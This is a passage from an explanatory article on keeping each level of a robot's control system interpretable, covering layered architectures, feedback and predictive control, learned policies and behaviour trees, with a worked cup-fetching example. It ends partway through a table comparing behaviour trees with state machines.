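# Keeping Every Level of a Robot's Control System Interpretable

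## What are the levels of a robot's control system, and what does it mean to understand one?

A robot's control system turns a goal and a stream of sensor readings into motion. Engineers usually build it in levels, each with its own task and time scale. At the top, a planner chooses what to do, for example which room to drive to or which object to pick up. Below it, a sequencer runs skills in order. A skill is a reusable unit of behaviour, such as grasping an object or driving to a room. At the bottom, motor controllers move the joints and wheels.

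Interpretability is the degree to which a person can explain a component's behavior from its design, state and records. It has to be assessed separately at each level, because a robot can have a plan that anyone can read and a lower-level grasping routine that nobody can explain.

### Tasks, rates and messages

Speed is the main reason for the split. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) gives cycle times for 3T, a three-level design tested on robots at NASA and elsewhere. Its planner took seconds to tens of seconds per cycle, its sequencer tenths of a second, and its bottom level milliseconds. Feedback at the individual motors can run faster than 1,000 cycles a second, according to *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024). Obstacle avoidance needs a fast loop, so it belongs near the bottom.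 Path planning is slow and would delay anything that had to wait for it.

When a robot is sent to fetch a cup from a rack, the planner receives the request, looks up stored information about the building, and sends down a short list: drive to the rack, pick up the cup, bring it back. The sequencer receives an item from that list, starts the matching skill, watches for the event that ends it, and reports the outcome to the planner. The motor controllers receive target positions or speeds many times a second and send back measurements. The tracking error is the difference between the target and the measured value. In the scheme of Matni and colleagues, a planned trajectory goes down to the feedback controllers and the tracking error comes back up.

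The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Hierarchical Control*, writes the same arrangement as three functions. Let S be what a layer remembers, P the reports and C the commands:

- remember: S × P(from below) × C(from above) → S
- command: S × P(from below) × C(from above) → C(to the layer below)
- tell: S × P(from below) × C(from above) → P(to the layer above)

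All three functions take the same inputs. If they involve no chance, anyone who has the functions, along with a layer's memory and its two inputs at a given moment, has everything that determined its output. This is close to the best case for interpretability, but it doesn't establish whether a person could follow the functions.

The textbook's worked example is a delivery robot. Its top layer holds a list of named places, looks up the coordinates of the next one, and sends them to the middle layer with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates, turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches something, and reports whether it arrived. Only the top layer uses the names, so if the coordinates stored under "storage" are wrong, the middle layer will drive to the wrong spot and correctly report that it reached the coordinates it was given. The example's code also moves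 on to the next place after a timeout just as it does after an arrival, so the list of places still to visit doesn't show whether a delivery was completed or abandoned.

Engineers don't all divide the control system into the same levels. Matni and colleagues put trajectory planning in the middle, where 3T has its sequencer. In 3T, "skill" means a piece smaller than a whole grasp, such as tracking a handle with the camera or closing the gripper on contact, and skills belong to the bottom level. *Separation of Levels and Separation of Concerns*, from the European robot software project RobMoSys, uses "skill" for the larger unit and puts the skill level where symbols are translated into settings. For example, "move to kitchen" becomes a destination for the path planner and a configuration for the parts that locate and drive the robot. An error in this translation makes the motion wrong even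 though the symbol is correct, so the translation is a place to look when tracing a fault.

### From sense-plan-act to three layers

The first robot control systems used a different design, called sense-plan-act, which *Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system* (2013) describes as the dominant scheme from the late 1960s. The system built a model of the world from sensor data, computed a plan from the model, and carried out the plan, with information flowing only in that direction. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), researchers regarded execution as the easy part and put nearly all their effort into planning and world modelling.

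An engineer could easily inspect such a robot's plan and its model of the world by printing out the two data structures that held them. But planning was slow, and the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot also went on to run the later steps in a situation they did not fit. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop. The robot's place in the plan implicitly encoded assumptions about the world, so a printout of the plan showed the next step but not whether the reasons for it still held.

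*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) divides the problem by behaviour instead. Its subsumption architecture starts with a complete controller that only avoids contact with objects. Engineers debug this layer thoroughly and then never alter it. A second layer makes the robot wander, a third makes it explore places that look reachable, and Brooks's list continues through map building to reasoning about how objects behave. Each new layer can read data from the layers below and replace their values with its own, while the lower layers keep running as before. Each layer consists only of small finite state machines (programs with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them) joined by "wires" that carry messages.

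This helped with inspection because any layer, together with those beneath it, formed a working robot that an engineer could test by running it. The individual machines were also small enough to read. But the robot no longer had a central account of its purpose, or a plan that an engineer could print. A steering command might come from the obstacle layer or from an override two layers up, depending on which signals were active at that instant.

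Brooks expected that the lower layers would never need changing. Hartley and Pipitone, whom Gat quotes, experimented with the architecture and reported in 1991 that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. Gat adds that Herbert, a subsumption robot built to collect soda cans, was never recorded completing its whole task flawlessly. He was promoting a rival design when he wrote this, and he concedes that Herbert had a harder job than the robots he compares it with. Hartley and Pipitone's complaint about modularity seems more serious because it concerns how the design works rather than one robot's record.

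Tooth, one of Gat's comparison robots, was a 30 cm long machine that in 1989 found styrofoam cups and carried them to a light. Its higher layers passed advice to the lower ones instead of overwriting their results. It ran dozens of trials without failing, but someone had to rewrite its program to give it a different task. A middle layer addressed this problem. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) proposed reactive action packages, or RAPs, which handle monitoring and replanning while the robot acts. Gat credits Firby's 1989 thesis with the earliest description of the three-layer architecture, and at least three groups, including Gat's, arrived at similar designs at about the same time.

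A RAP is a written procedure with branches. Bonasso and colleagues give an example in which a robot attaches itself to a spacecraft. If the hull is ferrous, the robot approaches and attaches magnetically. If not, it approaches and grips. In either case, it then waits for the signal that docking has succeeded. An engineer can tell from those few lines that the robot will try to grip an aluminium hull.

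Gat argues that three layers recur because algorithms differ in what information they store. The controller at the bottom keeps almost no memory, the sequencer keeps a record of what has happened, and the deliberator (his name for the planner) makes predictions. He also says controllers should "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect their own failures even when they can't prevent them. Both ideas help a person looking for a fault, because expectations about the future are in one place, the history of attempts is in another, and controllers report failed behaviours to the levels above.

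In practice, the layers were not always separated this clearly. Alfred, a robot that Gat describes in detail, handled collisions in its controller rather than its sequencer, because stopping alone would have left the motors pressing against the obstacle. Its wandering routine was written in the controller's language, although by Gat's own rule it belonged to the sequencer, so anyone who relied on the architecture diagram to debug it would have looked in the wrong layer.

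### Where neural networks come in

In all these designs, people wrote the rules at every level. A neural network is a large arithmetic procedure whose constants, the weights, come from training on examples. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, and no programmer assigns meanings to them.

Two kinds of network matter most for robots. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. For example, given an image of a kitchen and the instruction "fetch the cup", it can produce a list of steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot motions. Some VLAs generate motions as tokens, the same kind of unit language models use for text. Others have a separate part, called the action expert, that generates the motions, alongside the part that processes images and text.

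*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the resulting stack. VLMs, text-only language models or programs written by such models do the planning. VLAs do much of what hand-written skills used to do. Below the VLAs, the survey still places analytic controllers, which engineers derive from equations. For example, inverse kinematics computes the joint angles that put the hand at a given point. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, a reasoning module runs 10 times a second, an action module produces motions at 120 steps a second, and an inverse-kinematics controller tracks them.

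Learned networks have moved into the top and middle levels, and less often into the bottom. The borders between levels are also becoming harder to find. The VLA π0.5, for example, uses one model to write out a subtask in words and then generate the motion for it. General-purpose models can now control a robot without robot-specific training. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, given camera views and feedback, issued hand movements directly and succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 simulated tasks. In their comparison, the best trained robot policy (a network that maps observations to actions) succeeded in 19.34%. Both figures are low and come from simulation, but they show that one network can choose the goal and steer the hand with performance comparable to specialised systems.

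*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) criticizes robots' planning hierarchies for typically being fixed and designed by hand, and calls for hierarchies with the flexibility of deep learning. But a hand-designed boundary between levels helps interpretability, because a person can read the command one level sends to the next. When a single network covers both levels, that readable command is lost unless the designers deliberately keep it, as they did in π0.5 with its written subtask.

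### What it means to understand a level

An engineer can see all of a robot's data without understanding its behaviour. A seven-joint arm that logs the position, speed and motor current of each joint 1,000 times a second produces 21,000 numbers every second, and an engineer who has all of them may still have no idea why the arm stopped. Neural networks are the extreme case, because researchers with access to the model can copy out every weight and activation exactly and may still not know why it behaves as it does.

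Interpretability is different from explanation, which is an account of a decision given to a person. A robot that reports "the cup slipped" when its hand never touched the cup has given an explanation, but an inaccurate one. Engineers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour. An engineer can work out exactly what a simple joint controller did, even though the controller gives no explanation. Conversely, a language model can produce fluent reasons for a motion that came about in some other way.

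How much a person has to understand depends on their job. A control engineer tuning the arm works on a timescale of milliseconds and needs to see the commanded position, the measured position and the motor's effort; the plan hardly matters. An operator supervising the robot needs to know, early enough to step in, which skill is running, what comes next, and whether the robot is stuck or just slow, and would only be distracted by joint currents.

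An accident investigator may not be able to repeat the event and has to line up the records from each level on one clock, to see the cup's position in the planner when the grasp began, which skill was active, and what the joints did in the next second. A passer-by needs far less, mainly where the arm will move next and whether the robot has detected a person in the way. Passers-by don't read logs, so the robot has to convey this through its movements, lights or voice.

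So a level can be clear to one of these people and opaque to another, which makes the question "is it interpretable?" too vague. Three narrower tests make the judgement more definite.

1. Can a person predict what the component will do in a given situation?
2. When it misbehaves, can a person find the cause?
3. Does a person know what change would correct the fault?

An engineer can often calculate what a joint controller will do, and can predict what a RAP will do by following its branches. To predict what a VLA will do, engineers usually run it many times, which might show that it grasps a certain mug on eight attempts out of ten. That rate is useful to a production manager, but it gives an operator little basis for predicting whether the next attempt will succeed.

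Passing the second test means naming a specific cause, such as a stored value, a condition or a worn part. "The policy failed" only names the component. Passing the second test doesn't guarantee passing the third. Hartley and Pipitone's experience shows that an engineer may see clearly what is wrong in a low-level behaviour and still be unable to change it without disturbing everything above it. With learned policies, engineers may instead fix a fault by adding training examples without finding out what caused it, and then they can't be sure what else the retraining changed.

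An operator's access to each level also matters. In 3T, interpreters run the RAPs and the planning rules, so an operator can modify them while the robot is in service, whereas the skills typically have to be compiled beforehand. An operator who diagnoses a fault may therefore be able to fix it if it is in a RAP or planning rule, but may need to call the manufacturer if it is in a skill.

### The cup on the rack

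Suppose the robot sent for the cup drives to the rack, reaches out, and closes its hand 6 cm below the cup. The fault could be at any level of its control system.

The planner may be using the wrong position for the cup. If somebody raised the shelf by 6 cm after the robot last recorded that position, every level below the planner would precisely carry out a wrong command.

The skill sequence may instead lack a check. In that case, the reaching skill ran out of time with the hand still 6 cm too low, and the sequence closed the hand anyway because no condition required the cup to be between the fingers first. The delivery robot had the same timeout problem.

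If a learned policy performs the grasp, the error may come from its training. Perhaps the cup stood at the same height in nearly all the demonstrations, and the network reproduces the motion that ends at that height even though the camera shows the cup higher up.

The last candidate is mechanical. If the arm is stretched out level and the shoulder joint sags by 5 degrees, a hand 70 cm away drops by about 6 cm, even when the plan, the sequence and the policy's target are all correct.

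The closed hand would look much the same in each case, but the repairs differ: update the stored position, add a condition, collect new demonstrations and retrain, or service the joint. A condition that checks for the cup between the fingers would keep the hand from closing on air whatever the cause. A second attempt might then succeed if the reach had run out of time, but with any of the other three faults, the robot would again arrive 6 cm low.

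## How can motor control be kept understandable?

The motor controller for a single joint can be a formula short enough to work through by hand, and an engineer can use it to calculate how far the joint will miss its target under a given load. Prediction gets harder when many joints move together and the robot touches things. It gets harder still when a trained network replaces the formula, as in many walking robots and in the whole-body controller of the humanoid system Helix 02.

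### One joint and a heavy gripper

A feedback controller measures where a joint is, compares that with where it should be, and sets the motor accordingly. A common law for one joint is:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × speed

Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). The gain Kp works like the stiffness of a spring. With Kp = 50 N·m per radian, a joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target gets a torque of 5 N·m towards it. Kd adds damping, a torque that opposes the joint's motion and is zero when the joint is still.

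A joint is stable if it settles after a disturbance instead of swinging further and further. Suppose the arm has a moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) of 0.5 kg·m². The joint returns fastest without overshooting when Kd is 2√(Kp × inertia), which here is 10 N·m per radian per second. With a Kd of 2, the arm would swing past its target several times before stopping. In this idealised joint, any positive Kp and Kd give stable motion. On a real arm, measurements arrive slightly late and the motor takes time to respond, so with a very large Kp the motor can keep pushing the joint towards a target it has already passed, and the swings grow.

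Arm controllers often add a torque that holds up the arm's own weight, calculated from a model of the arm. Suppose a technician fits a gripper 0.85 kg heavier than the one in the model, and the robot reaches for the cup with its arm horizontal and the gripper 0.6 m from the shoulder. The calculated torque is too small by 0.85 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 5 N·m. The shoulder sinks by 5 / 50 = 0.1 radians before the spring-like term supplies the missing torque. This lowers the hand by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 m, or 6 cm.

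Raising Kp to 500 would cut the drop to 6 mm, but the arm would also push ten times as hard for every centimetre that a person or a shelf displaced it, and the delays would matter more. The usual remedy is an integral term, which adds up the error over time and multiplies the sum by a third gain, Ki. While the hand hangs below its target, the sum and the torque both grow. Once the joint rests on its target, the other two terms are zero, so the integral term must supply all of the missing 5 N·m. An engineer can divide that torque by 9.81 × 0.6 to find the mass missing from the model, 0.85 kg. Once the model includes that mass, the integral term should settle near zero.

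The settled value gives the size of the missing torque but not its cause. A cable dragging on the arm or friction in the joint could also produce 5 N·m. Moving the arm helps to distinguish these causes. The torque from a weight halves when the arm points 60 degrees above the horizontal, whereas the torque from friction changes sign depending on the direction from which the arm approaches its position.

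The integral term also causes problems. If a shelf blocks the hand, the sum keeps growing and the arm jumps when it comes free, so engineers cap the sum. Too large a Ki makes the joint unstable even without delays. With the new gripper fitted, the limit is Kp × Kd / inertia, or about 620. Once the integral term has reduced the tracking error to zero, an operator who watches only that error won't notice that the model has the wrong weight.

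With the integral value recorded, this controller does well on all three tests of interpretability. An engineer can predict the 6 cm drop, trace it to the weight, and correct one number.

### Predictive control and safety filters

Model predictive control replaces the fixed formula with a calculation that runs with new measurements in every control cycle. The program uses a model of the robot to compute how the arm would move over a short period, perhaps a second, under different sequences of commands. It scores each sequence with a weighted sum, for example of the hand's distance from the cup, the motor effort and the jerkiness of the motion. It then selects the lowest-scoring sequence that respects a list of limits and sends only the first command to the motors.

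An engineer can inspect the predicted path, the size of each cost term, and the active constraints, which are the limits that the chosen path runs up against. When the hand stops below the cup, the engineer can start with the predicted path. If it ends at the cup but the real hand ends 6 cm lower, the model is wrong, as it would be with the heavy gripper. If the predicted path also ends 6 cm low, the cause is in the target, the costs or the limits. For example, a rule that keeps the forearm 3 cm from the shelf above may be active at the end of the path. The engineer can remove that rule, rerun the calculation offline and see whether the predicted path reaches the cup.

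The weights are harder to understand than the limits. Doubling the weight on effort changes the balance among all the terms, and the effect depends on the posture and the task. Many solvers also search only near a starting guess, so two almost identical situations can lead to different paths, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. A solver that runs out of time may return a path it has not finished improving. Such a path needs a flag in the record, because it would otherwise look like a finished solution.

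A safety filter is a smaller calculation placed between a controller and the motors. It replaces any proposed command that would break a safety condition with the nearest one that would not. One common kind limits the speed towards an obstacle in proportion to the distance left before a required margin. Suppose the hand is 12 cm from the shelf, the margin is 2 cm, and the rule allows 2 cm/s for each centimetre beyond the margin, so the hand may approach at up to 20 cm/s. If the controller proposes 50 cm/s, the filter sends 20 cm/s, and the system can record both speeds and the name of the rule that applied.

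The filter needs only the controller's output, so the controller above it can be a network that nobody can interpret. An engineer knows exactly when and by how much the filter intervened, but not why the network proposed 50 cm/s. The protection also depends on accurate measurements. If the robot has measured the shelf's height incorrectly, the filter will keep the hand away from the wrong place.

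### Why readable formulas can still give unpredictable motion

The feedback law for one joint assumes a fixed inertia, but in an arm the inertia at the shoulder depends on the elbow's angle. If the elbow folds so that the gripper is 0.3 m from the shoulder instead of 0.6 m, the extra 0.85 kg contributes a quarter as much inertia. Swinging the elbow also exerts a torque on the shoulder. Engineers can write exact equations for these effects in a seven-joint arm, but they generally need a simulator to find out where the hand will go.

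Contact with the ground makes a robot's motion even harder to predict. Each foot is either on or off the ground, so a four-legged robot has 16 combinations of contacts, each with its own equations of motion. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) treats walking as smooth phases separated by contact events. Near a known gait, linear formulas can compute suitable corrections for small deviations, both within a phase and across a contact. An engineer can therefore analyse a gait piece by piece, as long as the robot stays close to it. If a foot lands early on a loose stone, different equations apply, and the robot may fall even though every joint is following its control law.

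### Controllers learned as trees

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training adjusts its policy (the rule for choosing actions) to increase a numerical reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates policies that are readable by design from surrogate models, which imitate an opaque policy in a readable form. If a readable model, such as a decision tree, replaces the neural network, engineers can read the policy that controls the motors. If the network still controls the motors, the tree is only an explanation and may misrepresent what the network does.

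Interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) are readable by design. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) built them from yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a short linear formula for the command.

A tree of yes-or-no questions is hard to train with gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would change the result, but a small change to a question's threshold usually changes nothing, so the calculation doesn't show how to improve it. Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, in which each question used a weighted combination of all the inputs and the tree blended both answers, then converted it to hard yes-or-no questions. The converted tree could behave very differently. In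 one of Paleja and colleagues' comparisons, a soft tree scored the full 1,000 points on a pole-balancing task, while its converted version scored 5.

An ICCT uses hard questions throughout training. When it computes a command, it keeps only the most heavily weighted input in each question and follows one branch. In the paper's small example, the inputs are 2 and 3, their weights are 2 and 1, and the offset is 1. The ICCT keeps the first input, computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and takes the left branch because 3 is above zero. A person can read this question as "is the first input above 0.5?" A soft question would give the left branch a probability of 0.95, and the training program uses the slope of that probability curve to adjust the weights. The program selects the inputs for each leaf's formula in a similar way, after the designer decides how many to allow.

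All six test tasks were simulated, and none involved a robot arm or leg. The table compares trees whose leaf formulas each use two inputs with the best of three ordinary networks of different sizes. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a controller, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Tree size | Tree score | Best network's parameters | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 leaves, 29 parameters | 1,000.0 | 79 | 1,000.0 |
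| Land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | 8 leaves, 101 parameters | 258.4 | 68,610 | 298.5 |
| Steer along a curving lane | 16 leaves, 125 parameters | 458.5 | 69,377 | 478.2 |
| Smooth traffic on a one-lane ring | 16 leaves, 125 parameters | 121.9 | 151 | 121.8 |
| Smooth traffic on a multi-lane ring | 16 leaves, 205 parameters | 1,280.4 | 3,266 | 1,239.5 |
| Smooth traffic on a figure-8 road | 16 leaves, 125 parameters | 1,088.6 | 73,473 | 1,104.3 |

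The paper's reported gain of up to 33% comes from the multi-lane ring and is relative to the average of the three networks. The gain is about 3% relative to the best of them. Trees that imitated a network also did well on some tasks. One with 16 leaves scored 1,113.8 on the figure-8 road, more than any ICCT or ordinary network.

An engineer reading one leaf of a Lunar Lander tree would see that the side-engine command is 9.8 × tilt − 0.5 if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal speed is above −0.07 m/s and the rotation speed is above zero. This formula is close to the feedback law for the shoulder, with a gain of 9.8 on the tilt, and the conditions above it in the tree select which gain applies. Simpler formulas scored lower: trees with one input per formula averaged 190 points, just short of the 200 that count as a successful landing. Trees with two inputs per formula averaged 258,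 and those with all eight averaged 300.

Because each leaf covers a simple box of input values, a program can check every leaf and find the full range of commands the tree could issue. The checking time grows in proportion to the number of questions and the number of inputs. An engineer could confirm that a car's acceleration command never exceeds a set value when a person is within 5 metres. This guarantees only the command, because the car's motion also depends on the road, the tyres and other road users.

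A readable tree can still drive badly. In a simulation of a Michigan highway, a tree with four leaves and one input per formula made 30 unsafe lane changes. Another four-leaf tree, with two inputs per formula, completed ten test runs without a collision, a hard brake or an unsafe lane change. Paleja and colleagues also ran a tree on one of 14 small physical robots driving a figure-8, while a screen highlighted the branch in use.

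They then asked 34 people to calculate the outputs of a tree, a written version of a tree and a network from given inputs. People were faster with the tree and its written version than with the network, and rated both more interpretable. They also calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's. Practice did not widen the tree's advantage, and a picture of the traffic didn't help. The study tested whether people could work out a command, which is easier than predicting the robot's motion or finding a fault.

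### Matching neurons to strategies

Another approach keeps the network and looks for meaning in its individual neurons. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023), Wang, Xiao and colleagues presented a way to measure how interpretable those neurons are. They ran a trained policy many times, recorded each neuron's output along with the robot's state, and fitted a decision tree that predicts the output from the state. Each path through that tree is a condition, such as "thigh angle above this value and shin speed below that one", which a person may recognise as a strategy.

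Their three measures test how neatly neurons and conditions pair up:

- Variance measures how much a neuron's output varies while one condition holds. Lower is better.
- The mutual information gap compares, for each condition, the neuron most informative about it with the next most informative one. If the best neuron removes 70% of the uncertainty about whether the condition holds and the next removes 30%, the gap is 0.4, before a correction for conditions that overlap.
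- Modularity is high when a neuron carries information about one condition and little about the others.

The team compared six small network designs on balancing a pendulum, running in HalfCheetah (a simulated two-dimensional, two-legged runner) and driving from camera images. Neural circuit policies, which are inspired by a worm's nervous system, had the largest information gap on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, their gap was 0.216, compared with 0.145 to 0.188 for the other designs, and their neurons needed about four conditions each instead of nearly six.

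The gap was also the only one of the three measures consistently associated with shorter descriptions, which an earlier human study had linked to faster and more satisfied readers. Modularity was above 0.9 for every design on every task, so it did little to distinguish the designs.

Two HalfCheetah neurons are the method's best examples. One followed the gait cycle and separated time on the ground from time in flight. The other peaked when a foot touched down too early and the runner was about to trip or flip forward, so an engineer could use it as an alarm. But these are correlations, and a neuron that peaks before a trip may have no effect on the legs. The tree's conditions also describe only single moments, using states that people chose beforehand. If a neuron tracks something other than those states, the tree will still give it a label, which may be misleading.

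### What 2025 and 2026 added

Recent work suggests that networks that control running are much harder to turn into decision trees than networks that balance a pole. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained trees of up to 1,024 leaves to imitate existing networks. On pole balancing, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. The gap was much larger on HalfCheetah (5,023 against 8,898) and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker (1,815 against 3,917). They suspect the limit on leaves caused the lower scores, but a tree with 1,024 leaves is already far too large for a person to hold in mind, even if following a single path is easy.

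To make a tree smaller, Ringer and Tokic's program prunes the branches that the policy visits least, reruns the task, and keeps the cut only if the reward stays above a limit. It records each accepted cut and its measured effect, so an engineer can review how the tree was reduced. A spacecraft-landing tree kept about 78% of its network's reward at 32 leaves, down from 90% at 1,024. On a real robot, this procedure could remove an important branch, such as one that helps the robot recover from a stumble. That branch might run once in a thousand steps, and if nothing trips the robot during the reruns, removing it won't lower the reward. Ringer and Tokic measured interpretability by the number of leaves and did not test the trees on people.

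Better displays help with small systems. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) turns a pole-balancing policy into a decision tree and highlights the rules in use as the pole moves. It also maps the tree's choices for every pole angle and speed, with the cart's position and speed fixed at zero. That map covers two of the system's four variables. A walking policy can have 48 inputs, so a map of two would leave out 46 that might matter.

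For legged robots, researchers have had more success describing what a network does than replacing it. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides the motion of a trained HalfCheetah policy into repeating phases that a person can follow. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) extended the idea to Walker2d and a four-legged simulated body, and found clearer, more regular rules for transitions between phases than an existing method did. An engineer could use such phases to identify where in the stride a fall began, but not which part of the network caused it.

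*QuadKAN* (2025) builds a four-legged robot's control network itself from splines, which are curves joined from short pieces. Each piece affects the output only over a small range of inputs, which suits a gait that is smooth within a phase but changes sharply when a foot touches the ground. An engineer can plot and read a single curve, but each command depends on many curves at once, and it is still hard to understand how they combine.

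Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, measured how broadly a walking robot's control network responds to its inputs. They used the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The network for the four-legged robot Spot has 48 inputs and 12 joint commands, so its table has 576 entries. They summarized the table with one number, its effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the relative strengths of the table's independent response patterns. The effective rank is 4 when there are four equally strong patterns and near 1 when a single pattern dominates.

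Across all states, plain networks and a design called SimBa, which adds normalization and shortcut connections, had almost the same rank, 9.85 and 9.77. The team then separated states with at most one foot on the ground from states with three or four. SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher in the first group than in the second, while the plain networks' rank was only 0.11 higher. States with two feet down, which make up much of a trot, were in neither group.

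On a physical Spot, five SimBa policies also shook the joints less than five plain ones. The two designs differ in several ways, so the response pattern may not be what made the motion smoother. When Tommaselli and colleagues overtrained the policies, the plain networks developed a similar difference between the two groups of states, but their reward for good gait did not improve. They recommend inspecting a policy when the rank changes but behaviour doesn't improve. The rank alone isn't enough to identify which input caused a stumble or what to change.

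Their walking networks output target positions for the joints, and robots of this kind typically use a feedback law like the shoulder's to turn these targets into torques. An engineer can therefore compare each joint's target with its measured angle even when the network that set the target is opaque. But the two can differ on a robot that works properly. A network trained on an arm that sags by 0.1 radians can learn to set its targets 0.1 radians too high so that the hand arrives at the right height. An engineer who adds an integral term to remove this 0.1 radian tracking error will send the hand 6 cm above the cup.

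## How can the sequencing of skills be kept understandable?

Engineers usually write the sequencer, the level above the motor controllers, as a finite state machine or a behaviour tree. Both have diagrams that a person can follow box by box. But a diagram can look right even when the code behind one of its boxes is wrong.

### State machines

When the sequencer is a finite state machine, like the small ones in Brooks's layers, the robot runs the activity that belongs to its current state. A transition is an arrow to another state, labelled with the event that triggers it. In the cup task, the event "arrived" would take the robot from driving to searching, and "cup found" would take it from searching to grasping. An operator who knows the current state can see everything that might come next by looking at its outgoing arrows.

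*Hierarchical and State-based Architectures for Robot Behavior Planning and Control* (Allgeuer and Behnke, 2018) gives the example of a robot goalkeeper that waits for a button press, walks to its place in the goal and monitors the ball. From there it may dive, or walk to a better position and go back to monitoring. The paper's software keeps a queue of upcoming states, so an engineer can see what the robot is due to do next, although any state may clear or rearrange the queue. The software doesn't require a table of transitions, and the rules for leaving a state can be written in that state's own code. An engineer who wants the full diagram then has to read the code for every state.

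State machines get harder to read when the same event can occur in any state. A robot's battery can run low during any activity, for example, so every other state needs a transition to the recharging state. If each of n states can lead to every other, there are n(n − 1) transitions, which is 20 for five states and 380 for twenty. Engineers can reduce the number of transitions by grouping states into nested machines, but they still have to work out the transitions inside each group.

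### A behaviour tree for the cup

Behaviour trees came to robotics from video games, where they control characters. A program checks the tree from its root at a fixed rate, and each check is called a tick. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) describe the standard nodes in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*. The nodes at the ends of the branches are actions, which run skills, and conditions, which test whether something is true. At each tick it receives, an action returns success, failure or running, while a condition returns only success or failure.

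The nodes above them decide which branch receives the tick:

- A sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns failure or running. It returns success only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback, also called a selector, ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns success or running. It returns failure only if all of them fail.
- A decorator has one child and changes its result or repeats it.

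A small tree for the cup task could look like this:

- Sequence with memory
  - Go to rack (action)
  - Fallback
    - Cup in view? (condition)
    - Search shelves (action)
  - Grasp cup (action)
  - Cup in hand? (condition)
  - Return (action)

"With memory" means the sequence skips children that have already succeeded. Suppose the tree ticks ten times a second, the drive takes 20 seconds each way, the search takes 1 second and the grasp takes 4 seconds. The hand closes 6 cm below the cup, but the grasp skill still returns success because its code checks only that the fingers have finished closing.

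| Tick | Nodes ticked and what they return | Root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Go to rack: running | running |
| 201 | Go to rack: success. Cup in view?: failure. Search shelves: running | running |
| 202–210 | Cup in view?: failure. Search shelves: running | running |
| 211 | Cup in view?: success. Grasp cup: running | running |
| 212–250 | Grasp cup: running | running |
| 251 | Grasp cup: success. Cup in hand?: failure | failure |

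At tick 211 the fallback succeeds as soon as the cup is in view, so it doesn't tick the search again. At tick 251 the sequence stops, and the robot stays at the rack. The record shows that the grasp returned success and then a check failed, so an engineer knows to examine the grasp first.

If a developer deletes "Cup in hand?", the first 250 ticks stay the same and the rest change:

| Tick | Nodes ticked and what they return | Root returns |
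|---|---|---|
| 251 | Grasp cup: success. Return: running | running |
| 252–450 | Return: running | running |
| 451 | Return: success | success |

The robot comes back with an empty hand, but the tree returns success. The shorter tree is, if anything, easier to read than the original, and an operator watching the display would see every step marked as successful.

This can happen in trees for real robots too. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the tree of a health and safety inspection robot, which takes a waypoint from a list, drives there, explores the area, and repeats this up to ten times. When the list is empty, taking a waypoint fails. An inverter, a decorator that swaps success and failure, turns that failure into success because the round is complete. But the inverter covers all three steps, so a drive that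 failed because of a closed door would also count as a completed round, unless the code behind the driving node handles the failure itself.

The cup tree has another gap. Its sequence checks the hand only once, so a cup that falls on the way back goes unnoticed. A sequence without memory starts again from its first child on every tick. To keep the robot from repeating finished work, an engineer puts a condition in front of each group of actions:

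- Sequence without memory
  - Fallback: "Cup in hand?", otherwise go to the rack, find the cup and grasp it
  - Fallback: "At starting point?", otherwise return

If the cup falls, "Cup in hand?" fails on the next tick and the robot goes back for it. The order of the two fallbacks matters. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tree with the order reversed. The robot first makes sure it is at the delivery point, then leaves to fetch the object. As soon as it moves, the location condition fails and sends it back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely unless the number of ticks is limited. Each node returns the correct status throughout, and the faulty tree has the same nodes as the working one.

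### Readability, local change and growth

Iovino and colleagues also compared trees with state machines on a wheeled robot with an arm, using the same skills for both. To let the state machine recover from errors, they added a state that checks the situation after a failed action and chooses where to resume. In the table, an edit means adding, removing or replacing one box or link.

| | Behaviour tree | State machine |
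|---|---|---|
| Fetch one cube | 14 nodes, 13 links | 6 nodes, 18 transitions |
| Edits to add recharging | 8 | 8 |
| Find and fetch five cubes, then dock | 77 nodes, 76 links | 24 nodes, 90 transitions |
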